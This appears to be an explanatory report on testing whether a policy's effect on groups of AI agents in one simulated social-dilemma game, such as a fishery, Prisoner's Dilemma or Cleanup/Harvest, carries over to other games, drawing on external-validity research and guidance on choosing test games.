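# Testing whether a policy's effect in one multi-agent game carries over to another

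## What it means for a result to carry over

External validity is how far a causal finding holds outside the study that produced it. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About External Validity*, a guide from a political science research network, quotes the usual wording from Shadish and colleagues (2002): "whether a causal relationship holds over variation in persons, settings, treatments and outcomes." Social scientists have argued about external validity since the 1950s. The same question now comes up in research on artificial agents, where researchers test a rule, training method or instruction on a group of agents in one simulated game and then write as if the result held for groups of agents in general.

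Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, put five language-model agents in charge of a simulated fishery for up to twelve rounds. Each round, the agents chose their catches, and the fish left in the lake then doubled, up to the lake's capacity. Every agent needed seven units of fish a round, and an agent that ran short with no savings dropped out for good. In some runs the agents could only talk, while in others they could also write laws as short computer programs, vote on them, and had to follow any that passed. When the lake was well stocked, 52.5% of groups without law-making reached the last round without any agent starving, compared with 75.0% of groups with it.

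Suppose a company whose software agents share one computing budget reads this and wants to know whether letting them make their own laws would help. Rehm tried the same procedure in two poorer lakes. When the lake's capacity fell until total supply only just matched what five agents need, 5.0% of the groups survived intact, with or without laws. When it fell further, 2.5% survived intact with laws and 0% without. Even the gain in the rich lake is somewhat uncertain, with a p-value of .035 taken alone and .211 after correction for the six tests of this kind that Rehm ran. The benefit therefore already fails to show after a fairly small change, from a rich lake to a poor one, and applying the procedure to the company's agents would be a much larger change.

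An *agent* here is any program that picks actions, whether a language model that reads the situation as text, a neural network that learned by trial and error, or a fixed script. A *game* is the simulated environment, including its players, the actions open to them, what they can see, how long it lasts, and the *payoffs*, which are the points each player gets for each combination of actions. An agent's *co-players* are the others in the game, and they may be copies of the same model, different models or scripts. A *run* is one complete, independent play of the game by one group. Rehm ran each of eight models five times on each side of the comparison in each lake, for 40 runs a side. Each run had five agents, which makes 200 agents a side, but the unit to count is the run, because agents who share a lake and argue with each other don't give independent results.

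The literature uses *policy* in two senses. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from reward, a policy is one agent's own rule for choosing actions. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) defines it as a mapping from what a player observes to a probability for each action. The paper's closing lines use the phrase "informed policy-making", where the word has its everyday sense. This report uses *policy* in a sense close to the everyday one, to mean whatever an experimenter tests against a stated baseline, whether a rule of the game, a training method, an instruction or a way of playing handed to the agents. Rehm's law-making procedure is an example. We call one agent's own rule for choosing actions, such as a habit of taking ten fish a round, a *strategy*.

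### Greed, fear and the public goods game

Much of this research uses social dilemmas, games in which everyone does better if everyone cooperates but each player has some reason not to. Leibo and colleagues give three standard examples for two players. In each cell, the first number is the row player's payoff and the second is the column player's.

| Chicken | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
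| Defect | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

| Stag Hunt | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

| Prisoner's Dilemma | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Defect | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Any such table is described by four payoffs: R, the reward for mutual cooperation; P, the punishment for mutual defection; S, the sucker payoff for cooperating with a defector; and T, the temptation payoff for defecting against a cooperator. The game is a social dilemma when mutual cooperation is better than mutual defection (R > P), being exploited (R > S), and an even chance of exploiting or being exploited (2R > T + S), and players still have at least one motive to defect. The motive is greed when defecting against a cooperator is better than cooperating with one (T > R), and fear when cooperating with a defector is worse than defecting against one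 (P > S).

In Chicken, greed is the only motive to defect. Defecting against a cooperator yields 4 rather than 3, but a player who expects defection does better to cooperate and get 1 than to defect and get 0. In the Stag Hunt, the only motive is fear, because defecting yields less than cooperating against a cooperator (3 rather than 4) but more against a defector (1 rather than 0). The Prisoner's Dilemma has both motives, and defecting yields more whatever the other player does.

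The difference matters for transfer because a policy may change one motive and not the other. Suppose a fine of 2 points is imposed on anyone who defects against a cooperator, which lowers T by 2 in all three games. In Chicken, this removes the greed, and cooperating becomes the better choice whatever the other player does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the fear remains, so a player does better to cooperate only if it expects the other to cooperate more than half the time. The Stag Hunt had no greed to remove, but the fine still helps somewhat, because a player now does better to cooperate when the other's chance of cooperating is above one quarter, rather than one half. A group whose members all expect defection will still go on defecting. An experimenter who tested the fine only in Chicken would therefore overestimate how well it works in the other two games.

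With more players, the usual dilemma is the public goods game. Each of N players decides how much of an endowment to put into a common fund. The experimenter multiplies the fund by M and splits it equally, so every unit contributed returns M/N to each player, including the contributor. Economists call M/N the marginal per capita return. If M is above 1 and M/N is below 1, the group gains M − 1 on each unit and the contributor loses 1 − M/N.

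*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) and *The Memory Curse* (2026) both use a version with three players, one point each and M = 1.5, so M/N is 0.5. If all three contribute, the fund grows from 3 to 4.5 and each player ends the round with 1.5. If one player holds back, the fund grows from 2 to 3 and gives each player 1. The two contributors end with 1, and the free-rider ends with 2 because it also kept its point. If nobody contributes, everyone ends with 1.

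*Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (2026) also uses a public goods game, but with ten agents and M = 3, which gives a return of 0.3. For each unit contributed, the giver loses 0.7 and the group gains 2, whereas both figures are 0.5 in the three-player game. An agent should therefore contribute less in the ten-player game if it attends to its own loss, and more if it attends to the group's gain.

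### The effect of a policy in one game

Write Y for the outcome of a run, say the share of groups that survive or the points a group earns. The effect of a policy in game g is then

effect(g) = mean of Y over runs of g with the policy − mean of Y over runs of g without it.

The estimated effects for Rehm's three lakes are 22.5, 0 and 2.5 percentage points. The true effects could differ considerably from these estimates, because each comparison has only 40 runs on each side.

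Subtracting the outcome without a policy from the outcome with it measures the policy's effect only if everything else stays fixed. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with people that were designed this way. Each experiment paired two games with the same settings, such as group size, number of rounds and chat, but only one game let players pay to punish each other.

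A policy's measured effect depends on the baseline as much as on the policy. Rehm's fishery is based on GovSim, a simulation that Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) built in *Cooperate or Collapse* to test whether language models can share a resource without exhausting it. One of their policies adds a sentence to the instructions telling each agent what happens to the stock if everyone takes more than the lake can replace. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) repeated the test in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, with three runs per setting. Large models kept the fishery going with or without the sentence, and smaller models failed without it. Survival among the large models had almost no room to improve, so an effect near zero there wouldn't show that the advice is useless.

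### Four claims about transfer

The source game is the one in which someone found an effect, and the target game is the one to which they want to apply it. "The result carries over" can mean several things.

Saying that a result carries over can mean that the effect has about the same size in both games, or only that it has the same sign. Slough and Tyson (2025), in *Sign-Congruence, External Validity, and Replication*, call these exact and sign-congruent external validity. The first implies the second, but not vice versa. The company with the computing budget needs to know the size of the effect, because it has to weigh the benefit of law-making against the cost of drafting and voting. A theorist who holds that self-government helps groups to conserve needs only the sign. For both kinds of validity, Slough and Tyson require that the two studies measure the outcome in the same way and compare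 the same policy with the same baseline. Otherwise, the results may differ only because the studies were designed differently.

Someone who must choose among several policies cares about their ranking. In four dilemmas, Tewolde and colleagues compared four ways of sustaining cooperation among language models: repeated play, reputation, delegation to a mediator, and contracts with payments between players. Contracts and mediation were the most effective overall. The claim that the ranking carries over is stronger, because it requires the same order in every game. A ranking can also carry over when the signs of the effects do not. If policy A gains 10 points and policy B gains 5 in the source game, while A loses 2 and B loses 6 in the target game, the ranking carries over even though both policies do harm in the target game.

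The remaining claim is that the effect can be predicted from a game's features, even if it differs from game to game. Like a claim about ranking, this can hold even when the effect changes sign. Alsobay and colleagues fitted models to one set of public goods games and used them to predict the effect of punishment in new ones, where the models did better than both laypeople and experts. The most informative feature was whether the players could communicate. A feature that the effect depends on in this way is called a *moderator*. Establishing that an effect is predictable takes data from many games, whereas a single well-measured target game can refute a claim about sign.

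Across Rehm's three lakes, the size of the policy's effect does not seem to carry over, but its direction never reverses. The size may depend on scarcity. Three lakes provide little evidence for predicting the effect in a fourth.

### What can change between a study and its target

The definition from Shadish and colleagues names four things that can differ: the population, the treatment, the outcome and the context.

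The population is the set of agents. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports baseline cooperation rates ranging from 0.00 to 1.00 across models in the same game. These are levels of cooperation, not policy effects, but policy effects also vary between models. In Rehm's rich lake, law-making helped with five of the eight models and hurt with one, though each model had only five runs on each side of the comparison.

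The treatment is the policy as someone implements it. "Let the agents govern themselves" could mean majority voting or one agent enacting laws alone. In Rehm's poorest lake, intact survival was 2.5% with majority voting and 15.0% with a single lawmaker, a difference that might still be chance (p = .062). The outcome is what the experimenter measures. In the middle lake, laws did not improve intact survival, but groups with laws lasted 8.6 rounds on average, compared with 7.4 for groups without them. Readers would draw different conclusions from these runs depending on whether they care about delay or starvation.

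Moving to another game mainly changes the context. Findley, Kikuta and Denly (2021), in *External Validity*, describe settings as the environments in which a study's data arise, which fits a simulated game well. Context can change even when the mathematics stays the same. Piatti and colleagues wrote three versions of their simulation with identical resource dynamics, about fish, sheep on a pasture and river pollution, and the models did better with the fish. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) found that rescaling a game's payoffs, which leaves it formally the same, changes how much language models cooperate, by amounts that depend on the model and the language. Leibo and colleagues found, using two simulated games, Gathering and Wolfpack, that equal payoff tables don't guarantee equal behaviour among trained agents either.

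A new game usually changes more than the context. A fine of 2 points is a different treatment in a game where payoffs run into the hundreds, and an outcome such as survival has no counterpart in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Co-players are part of the population when the whole group is under study, but part of the context when the question is how one agent behaves among others.

It also matters whether a feature varied inside the original study. Rehm's groups always had five members, so those runs give no direct evidence about groups of fifty. Alsobay and colleagues used groups of 2 to 20 people, so they could estimate how the effect of punishment changes with group size within that range. Findley and colleagues separate generalizability, an inference from a sample to the population it came from, from transportability, an inference to a different population. Likewise, a researcher who defines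 a range of games and samples from it can generalize to the rest of that range on statistical grounds. The company's computing budget lies outside anything that Rehm sampled, so the company needs a further argument about which features of the fishery made law-making work and whether its own system has them.

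## Why transfer has to be measured

Sometimes a second experiment is unnecessary because the policy's effect in the target game can be calculated from the payoffs. For example, suppose that in Chicken, the Stag Hunt and the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the payoffs tabulated above, the policy is for both players to choose the action whose worst payoff is highest. In the baseline, both players choose by flipping a coin, and the outcome is the average payoff per player.

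Two players who each choose by flipping a coin reach each of the four cells a quarter of the time. In Chicken, each player therefore earns (3 + 1 + 4 + 0)/4 = 2 on average, and the average is also 2 in the other two tables.

| | Worst payoff from cooperating | Worst payoff from defecting | Action under the rule | Earnings with the rule | Earnings with coin flips | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
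| Chicken | 1 | 0 | Cooperate | 3 | 2 | +1 |
| Stag Hunt | 0 | 1 | Defect | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0 | 1 | Defect | 1 | 2 | −1 |

The rule raises earnings by half in Chicken but halves them in the Stag Hunt and the Prisoner's Dilemma, so a researcher who tested it only in Chicken would miss the losses. The effects differ because fear gives a cautious player a reason to defect in those two games but not in Chicken.

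The rule helps in every two-player social dilemma where S is above P. Both players then cooperate and earn R, which is above the average of the four payoffs because R > P and 2R > T + S. Where P is above S, the sign of the effect depends on the exact payoffs. If the payoff for mutual defection in the Stag Hunt rises from 1 to 3, the game is still a Stag Hunt and players who follow the rule still defect, but they now earn 3 while coin-flippers earn 2.5, so the effect becomes +0.5. The effect also depends on whether both players follow the rule. If one player in the Prisoner's Dilemma follows it and the other flips a coin, the follower earns 2.5, half a point more than the baseline, and the co-player's earnings fall to 0.5.

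All of this takes only arithmetic, because the payoffs determine what a player following the rule will do. The behaviour of an agent that learns by trial and error depends on the payoffs and on what it manages to learn.

### Gathering and Wolfpack

Leibo and colleagues showed in 2017 how much the learning can matter. They trained pairs of agents in two games played on a grid. In each, a player can move in four directions, turn left or right, stand still or fire a beam, and sees only the part of the map around it. An episode lasts 1,000 steps.

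In Gathering, players collect apples worth one point each, and a collected apple grows back after a delay. Players can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other player for a while. A hit earns no points, so the only reason to fire is to keep the apples for yourself. Leibo and colleagues therefore counted frequent use of the beam as defection. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one of them touches it, every wolf within a set radius gets a reward, which is larger if both are there. Here they counted hunting alone as defection and measured it as two minus the average number of wolves present at a capture.

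Each agent learned by deep Q-learning. A neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units takes in the agent's view o and estimates, for each action a, the total future reward Q(o, a) that the action will bring. Training repeatedly adjusts the estimate in light of the reward r that followed and the next view o′:

Q(o, a) ← Q(o, a) + α [r + γ max Q(o′, a′) − Q(o, a)]

α sets the size of the adjustment, the maximum is over the next actions a′, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The agent acted at random at a rate that fell from 100% to 10% during training, and otherwise took the action with the highest estimate. Each agent treated the other as part of the environment and did not model how it was learning.

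In both games, the agents responded to incentives largely as expected. In Gathering, after 40 million training steps, they fired more often when apples were scarce or when a hit removed the rival for longer. In Wolfpack, they hunted together more when joint captures had a bigger bonus or a wider radius.

A grid game has no single action for cooperating, so it has no ready-made payoff table. Leibo and colleagues estimated one, called an *empirical payoff matrix*. For Gathering, they used agents trained with plentiful apples and short removals as cooperators, and agents trained with scarce apples and long removals as defectors. They repeatedly drew agents from the two pools, had them play an episode, and entered each player's reward in the matching cell until the averages settled. This gave estimates of R, P, S and T for each version of the game. They did the same for Wolfpack, using agents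 from the settings that had most and least encouraged joint hunting. An empirical payoff matrix therefore depends on both the game and the agents chosen to represent cooperation and defection.

Most of the Gathering variants that produced social dilemmas were Prisoner's Dilemmas. Greed motivates defection because a player who removes the rival can take all the apples. Fear also motivates it, because a peaceful player facing a defector never gets time alone with the apples. Two defectors tend to take turns removing each other, so each gets some time alone with them. In Wolfpack, Leibo and colleagues found all three classic dilemmas, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. Someone who modelled the two situations by their payoffs alone could therefore use a Prisoner's Dilemma for both, and would expect any policy to work similarly in each.

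Leibo and colleagues then changed the agents. Agents with a higher discount factor, which value the future more, defected more in both games. Agents that learned from a larger store of recent experience, a million steps instead of 100,000, defected less in both. Agents with a larger neural network, however, defected more in Gathering but less in Wolfpack.

"Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas" proposes that defection is the harder behaviour to learn in Gathering and cooperation is the harder one in Wolfpack. To defect in Gathering, an agent has to aim at a moving rival, while peaceful apple-picking hardly depends on what the rival does. In Wolfpack, a lone wolf can ignore its partner, while joint hunting takes coordination. If a larger network mainly helps an agent learn the harder behaviour, it will produce more defection in Gathering and more cooperation in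 Wolfpack. A payoff table records what each behaviour earns but not how hard it is to learn.

This explanation is plausible, but Leibo and colleagues did not test it directly, for example by making the beam easier to aim. They compared only two network sizes and report neither the number of training runs nor a significance test, so chance is hard to rule out. They also do not say whether both games were Prisoner's Dilemmas in the versions used for the network comparison. Finally, defection means beam use in one game and lone captures in the other, so the reversal is in two related measures of behaviour rather than in one common outcome such as earnings.

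The experiment is now mainly of historical interest. Its networks were tiny and learned each game from scratch, whereas a language model usually has a great deal of prior training, so the results are a poor basis for predicting whether a larger language model will cooperate more. The experiment is still a clear example of how an effect can change direction because of something other than the payoffs.

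### Guilt and envy in Cleanup and Harvest

Even a policy that never does harm can be the wrong choice in a new game if another policy works better there. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) trained groups of five agents in two games where selfish behaviour brings immediate reward but harms the group later (*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*).

Cleanup is a public goods game. Apples grow in a field only while the water supply is clean enough. Waste keeps building up, and each episode starts with too much of it for any apple to grow. Somebody has to leave the field and clean, which earns nothing directly but benefits everyone. Harvest is a commons game, in which players share a stock that each is tempted to deplete. An apple is more likely to regrow when others are nearby. The chance per step is 5% with at least three apples within two squares, 0.5% with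 one, and zero with none. If the group strips a patch bare, it stays bare for the rest of the episode. In both games, an agent can give up one point to take 50 away from another agent.

The policies under test were two kinds of *inequity aversion*, a dislike of unequal outcomes. Hughes and colleagues adapted a formula that the economists Fehr and Schmidt proposed in 1999 to explain human behaviour in laboratory games. If r_i is what agent i earns and N is the number of agents, the agent acts as though its reward were

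U_i = r_i − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(r_j − r_i, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(r_i − r_j, 0),

where each sum runs over the other agents j. (This α is unrelated to the one in Q-learning.) The α term subtracts something when others earn more, which Hughes and colleagues compare to envy, and the β term subtracts something when others earn less, which they compare to guilt. They got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05. Suppose four agents have 10 points each and the fifth has 20. With α = 5, an envious agent on 10 points subtracts 5/4 × 10 = 12.5 and is left with −2.5. With β = 0.05, a guilty agent on 20 subtracts 0.05/4 × 40 = 0.5 and is left with 19.5. Since agents in these games collect apples at different moments, the comparison uses running totals in which older rewards gradually fade.

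The baseline was a group of agents with neither term, which failed to reach a good outcome in either game.

| | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Guilt | Large gain, if most of the group has it | Small gain when all five agents have it |
| Envy | No gain | Much larger gain than from guilt, even with one envious agent in five |

In groups of five guilty agents playing Cleanup, two ended up doing most of the cleaning. Hughes and colleagues explain that cleaning is the quickest way for a guilty agent to reduce its guilt, since it creates apples for others. An envious agent fines those who earn more, but being fined doesn't make cleaning more attractive. In Harvest, the group needs restraint, and a fine penalises over-picking when and where it happens. Guilt is a noisier signal there because the inequality between agents shifts with the layout of the apples. Hughes and colleagues tested part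 of this account by delaying the guilt signal in Cleanup and the envy signal in Harvest. The benefit disappeared in both cases, which suggests that the signals work by warning agents of a problem early.

Each policy's effect has the same sign in both games, but the policies' ranking changes. A developer who tested only in Cleanup would choose guilt and miss most of the available gain in Harvest. The developer would also need to decide what counts as a gain, because the envious groups in Harvest lost much of their earnings to fines.

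### How often one trial predicts the sign of another

Two pairs of games can show that effects and rankings sometimes change, but not how often. Development economists have run enough trials of similar programmes to estimate a rate. In *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?*, Vivalt (2020) used results on programmes such as cash transfers, deworming and microfinance to test how well one study's result predicts the effect of a similar programme on the same outcome somewhere else. The collection has 15,024 estimates from 635 papers on 20 types of programme, according to Collins's summary in *Generalisability*.

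Collins reports that, in the published article, an inference from one study to another gets the sign right about 61% of the time. Vivalt (2019) put the median at 67% in slides for a talk with the same title. Both figures are only a little better than a coin flip. The calculation uses far fewer than 15,024 estimates, because it needs outcomes that several papers measured. The slides give 649 results from 277 papers where at least two papers covered the same combination of programme and outcome, and 576 from 251 papers where at least three did.

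Vivalt's model treats the true effects of a programme in different places as draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ, so τ plays the role of the between-game spread. If μ and τ were known exactly, a new true effect would have the same sign as the average with probability

Φ(|μ|/τ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the spread equals the average effect, the chance is 84%. It falls to 67% when the spread is about 2.3 times the average, and to 61% when it is about 3.6 times. Vivalt estimates both quantities from the data, but the logic is the same. As a policy's average effect shrinks relative to its spread, a result from one place becomes less useful elsewhere.

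According to Vivalt, sampling error made up only 9% of the observed variation, so larger samples would not have removed most of the disagreement among the studies.

The 67% is a median, and the chance of a correct sign varied widely. It reached 90% for only a few combinations: bed nets and malaria, conditional cash transfers and school enrolment, and text-message reminders and attendance. For microfinance and financial literacy training, it was only slightly above 50% for most outcomes. A large average effect did not guarantee a high chance of a correct sign either. When Vivalt sorted the combinations into thirds by average effect and by spread, 13 of the 19 with the largest averages were also in the third with the largest spread, and for these the chance of a correct sign was 66%.

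It is hard to estimate from a single study how much an effect varies between places. In a blog post about an earlier version of the work, Vivalt reports a correlation of 0.54 between the spread across studies and the average standard deviation of the effects within them, but the relationship was much noisier for any one study. Similarly, more runs of a single game make the estimate for that game more precise without showing how much the effect varies in other games.

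The sizes of effects were harder to predict than their signs. Collins reports that a naive prediction of a new study's effect is likely to be wrong by about 249%. He also describes a comparison by DellaVigna and Linos (2022) of trials of nudges, which are small changes to how people are offered a choice. In academic journals, nudges raised take-up by 8.7 percentage points on average. In 126 trials by two American government "nudge units", the average was 1.4 points, which is still positive but less than a sixth as large. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples, so much of what looks like a failure to transfer may reflect an exaggerated first result.

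All these figures concern programmes for people, and applying the 61% or 67% to policies for simulated agents would itself be an untested inference. The figures still make it hard to treat transfer as the default, because Vivalt compared only programmes of the same type on the same outcome.

### The case for assuming transfer

One can reasonably argue for skipping the second test if the theory is sound, the policy changes something general about the agents, or testing is expensive.

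A good theory can make further experiments redundant, as in the worst-payoff calculation, where the payoffs and the rule together determined everything the players did. For Gathering and Wolfpack, a theory based on payoffs leaves out how hard each behaviour is to learn, and a researcher could not have discovered this omission from the payoffs alone. Expertise only partly solves this problem, since experts predicted the effects of punishment in new public goods games less well than a fitted statistical model did.

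Theories that people produce after seeing the results deserve particular caution. In the interview *Eva Vivalt's research suggests social science findings don't generalize* (Wiblin and Harris 2018), Vivalt was "quite skeptical" of most explanations for why a programme works in one place and fails in another, because people construct so many of them afterwards. But in an online discussion of the interview, *Do Prof Eva Vivalt's results show 'evidence-based' development isn't all it's cut out to be?*, Vivalt welcomed models that predict better and pointed out that the amount of unexplained variation depends on the model. In the 2019 slides, the single best explanatory variable reduced the variance between studies by about two thirds for deworming and children's weight, but by only about a fifth for cash transfers and enrolment.

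A theory is more credible when it makes a risky prediction about a game that nobody has run yet. The explanation from Leibo and colleagues yields such a prediction. If larger networks raise defection in Gathering because aiming is hard, then giving the beam automatic aim should shrink or remove the effect. If it didn't, that would count against the explanation and any forecast based on it.

Training for cooperation has sometimes carried over to games outside the training set, and a general disposition such as caring about fairness may be more likely to carry over than a trick specific to one game. Hughes and colleagues gave agents two such dispositions, guilt and envy, which the same formula defines in every game. Besides Cleanup and Harvest, they tested these agents in simple two-player games where pressing a button moves, adds or removes apples. Guilty agents gave apples away even when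 this could only reduce their own supply, and envious agents removed apples from a richer player although they gained nothing by it. The dispositions therefore showed up in several games, but their effect on the group still depended on the game, because the group sometimes needed cleaning and sometimes restraint. Hughes and colleagues call the success of inequity aversion "task-conditional". They add that guilty agents are quite easy to exploit, so the same disposition may also do less good among selfish co-players.

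The cost of testing is a stronger reason, and sometimes it is decisive. Suppose a policy brings a gain G in the target game if the sign carries over, and a loss L if it doesn't. If the chance of a correct sign is p, adopting the policy untested is worth

pG − (1 − p)L

on average. With p between 0.61 and 0.67, borrowed from Vivalt purely for illustration, and a loss as large as the gain, this comes to between 0.22G and 0.34G. Adopting the policy without a test is then better than doing nothing. It stops being better once the loss is more than about 1.6 times the gain at the lower value of p, or about twice the gain at the higher one.

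A test that revealed the effect's true sign would spare the adopter an expected loss of (1 − p)L, which is between 0.33L and 0.39L here. If the policy is easy to undo and a mistake does little harm, the test may take more resources than it saves, and trying the policy directly is sensible. If a mistake would do serious harm or be hard to reverse, a test is usually worth running. Real tests are imperfect and so somewhat less valuable, but simulated ones tend to need far fewer resources than field trials. Rehm could try law-making in each additional lake with 80 more runs.

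## Stating the claim and choosing the games

Another 80 runs in a fourth lake would show whether law-making helps in that lake. What the experimenter set out to claim, and why they picked that lake, determine whether the runs would also support a claim about fisheries or about agents that govern themselves. The experimenter has to decide both before the runs, because afterwards it is easy to narrow the claim to only the games where the policy worked, or to widen it to games that nobody tried.

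### Four levels of claim

Suppose the policy is to let players fine one another, the baseline is the same game without fines, and the outcome is the group's earnings. A researcher could make the claim "fines raise earnings" at four levels of generality.

| Level | Fines raise earnings... | Games the claim needs |
|---|---|---|
| One target game | in this company's scheduling simulator | That simulator |
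| A listed set | on average over these nine games | All nine, or a random draw from them |
| A family defined by parameters | on average over public goods games with 2 to 20 players, 1 to 30 rounds and a return of 0.06 to 0.7 per unit contributed | Games from across those ranges, picked by a stated rule |
| Multi-agent settings in general | wherever agents interact | No choice of games is enough |

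Even a claim about one game needs a full description of that game, including the co-players, the model version and the wording of the instructions. According to *The unappreciated heterogeneity of effect sizes* (2019), a paper on research methods in psychology, results vary by more than sampling error even when researchers repeat a study exactly. Two laboratories that run nominally the same game with slightly different prompts should also expect their results to differ by more than sampling error.

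A claim about a listed set of games should specify whether the policy helps on average or in every game. A large gain in one game can outweigh a loss in another, so the average effect can be positive even when the policy does harm in some games. The claim about every game takes many more runs to support, because each game needs enough runs of its own to rule out harm.

A claim about a family of games also depends on how much weight each part of the family gets. If every group size from 2 to 20 is equally likely, nearly half the games have more than 11 players. The average effect then mostly describes groups larger than the three or four agents someone may plan to deploy. Another researcher could weight small groups more heavily and get a different average from the same family, so the claim should state the weights.

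Nobody can list all multi-agent settings or sample them at random. Statisticians sometimes treat the sites of a trial as draws from an imaginary larger population, but *Estimating treatment-effect heterogeneity across sites* (2024) notes that this does not make them representative of any particular population outside the trial. The best support for a general claim is therefore a theory of why the policy works, plus a record of serious attempts to refute the claim in very different games. Weakening the claim to "fines usually raise earnings" doesn't help, because "usually" has no definite meaning until someone specifies which games the claim covers.

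### Famous games, chosen contrasts and even coverage

Researchers most often choose games for convenience. They use the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt, Cleanup or Harvest because the code exists and readers know what normally happens. This makes new results easy to compare with old ones and errors easier to spot. However, a game's fame is little evidence of how well it represents a range of games. A language model's training data also probably includes a great deal about the Prisoner's Dilemma, which may partly shape how the model plays it.

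The choice of games can change the conclusion. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, compared two learning algorithms, DQN and its successor Rainbow, on different subsets of Atari video games, with five training runs per game. Which algorithm performed better, and by how much, depended heavily on the subset. These were single-player games, but the same problem arises when a policy is tested on three or four familiar dilemmas.

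Purposive variation means picking games because they differ in a suspected moderator. Suppose fines help in a ten-round game with chat but not in a three-round game without it. Either the chat or the length could explain the difference. EGAP recommends a factorial design, which assigns the suspected moderator independently of the policy. Here, the researcher would run four games, one for each combination of chat and length, both with and without fines. This is often impractical in field experiments but easy in a simulator, where the researcher controls every feature.

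Purposive variation also helps when the target is a live system that nobody can experiment on. The researcher can pick some games where the effect should be weaker than in the target and others where it should be stronger. If the effect is positive in both groups of games and the target lies between them, the effect is positive in the target too. The runs can't confirm that the target lies between them, so that assumption rests on theory.

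The chosen games should include at least one where theory predicts no effect and another where it predicts a reversal. Suppose the three-player public goods game from earlier automatically fines anyone who contributes less than the group's average, then shares the proceeds equally.

The fines move points around without destroying any, so each extra point contributed still changes the group's earnings by M − 1. That is a gain of half a point in the usual game, where M is 1.5, but a loss of half a point if M is 0.5, because the fund shrinks what the players put in. If the fines work only by making agents contribute more, they should lower earnings at M = 0.5. If earnings don't fall, the agents may be judging when a contribution is worthwhile, which would be a better reason to expect good results in new games.

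With M = 4.5, each point contributed returns 1.5 points to the contributor, so self-interested agents will contribute everything even without fines, and adding fines should have no effect. If earnings still change, there is another cause. For example, the agents may be reacting to the extra text about fines in their instructions. Neither of these two games is a social dilemma, so their results should not count toward the average for a claim about dilemmas.

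Purposive variation covers only the moderators researchers thought of, and hand-picked games do not give a fair average for a family. *Empirica*, which describes a platform for online group experiments, attributes the testing of a few hand-picked conditions to laboratories having few participants. With more participants, researchers can define the dimensions along which a game may vary and let a procedure choose the conditions, which is even easier with simulated agents.

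A grid of parameter values quickly produces too many games. Fourteen parameters with only two values each already give 2¹⁴ = 16,384. Random draws avoid this but tend to leave some regions crowded and others empty. A *Sobol sequence* is a fixed list of points that fills the space more evenly, because each new batch of points falls into the gaps left by earlier ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, one such sequence begins 0, 0.5, 0.75, 0.25, 0.375, 0.875, 0.625, 0.125, so each eighth of the scale contains exactly one of the first eight points.

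The sequence does this for every parameter at once. If group size ranges from 2 to 20 players and game length from 1 to 30 rounds, the point (0.5, 0.5) becomes a game with 11 players and about 16 rounds. The next two points, (0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75), become games with about 16 players and 8 rounds, and about 7 players and 23 rounds. The researcher can stop after any number of games and still have reasonable coverage. Alsobay and colleagues chose 320 of their experimental conditions this way.

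Even coverage suits claims about families of games, and it can reveal unsuspected moderators as long as they are among the parameters. However, varying the parameters of a public goods game will never produce a fishery game. Even coverage also produces some strange games. With two players and a return of 0.06, for instance, M is only 0.12, so contributing destroys value and there is no dilemma. The written claim should include the rule for discarding such cases, because otherwise the researcher could discard inconvenient results too.

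Evidence from field experiments is mixed on whether choosing sites carefully works better than choosing them at random. In *Selecting Experimental Sites for External Validity*, Gechter, Hirano and colleagues (2024) used data from South Asia and an economic model of how effects differ between places. They found that policies based on randomly selected sites, or on the sites with the largest expected effects, did much worse than policies based on the best choice of sites. By contrast, in *AExGym* (2024), a standard design method that picked sites by their recorded features did worse than random selection at a different task, predicting the sign of the effect at sites where nobody had run the experiment.

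The two results don't directly conflict, since the tasks and methods differ. Deliberate selection probably helps when the researcher has a good model of what drives the effect, but it can mislead when the recorded features are the wrong ones. Without such a model, random or space-filling selection is the safer default for a family of games. Picking the games where the policy is expected to do best is a poor choice with or without a good model.

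When the target games are known but too numerous to test them all, a researcher can test a subset chosen to represent the rest. *Externally Valid Selection of Experimental Sites via the k-Median Problem* (2024) treats site selection as a standard optimisation problem of choosing k sites to minimise the total distance from each site of interest to its nearest chosen site. A researcher with 40 target games and the budget for six could do the same, but would have to decide what makes two games "close". For learning agents, comparing payoff tables alone would be a poor way to measure closeness.

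### Where to find games

Using an existing suite of games saves a lot of work. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) offers nine grid games, mostly adapted from an older suite called Melting Pot. They include versions of Cleanup and Harvest, as well as games in which agents can mine gold together or iron alone, eat mushrooms that reward only other players, or give away tokens that grow in value when given. Guo and colleagues check that each game is a dilemma by drawing a Schelling diagram, which plots the average earnings of cooperators and defectors against the number of co-players who cooperate. Training is at least 50 times faster than in Melting Pot, so testing a policy in all nine games is realistic.

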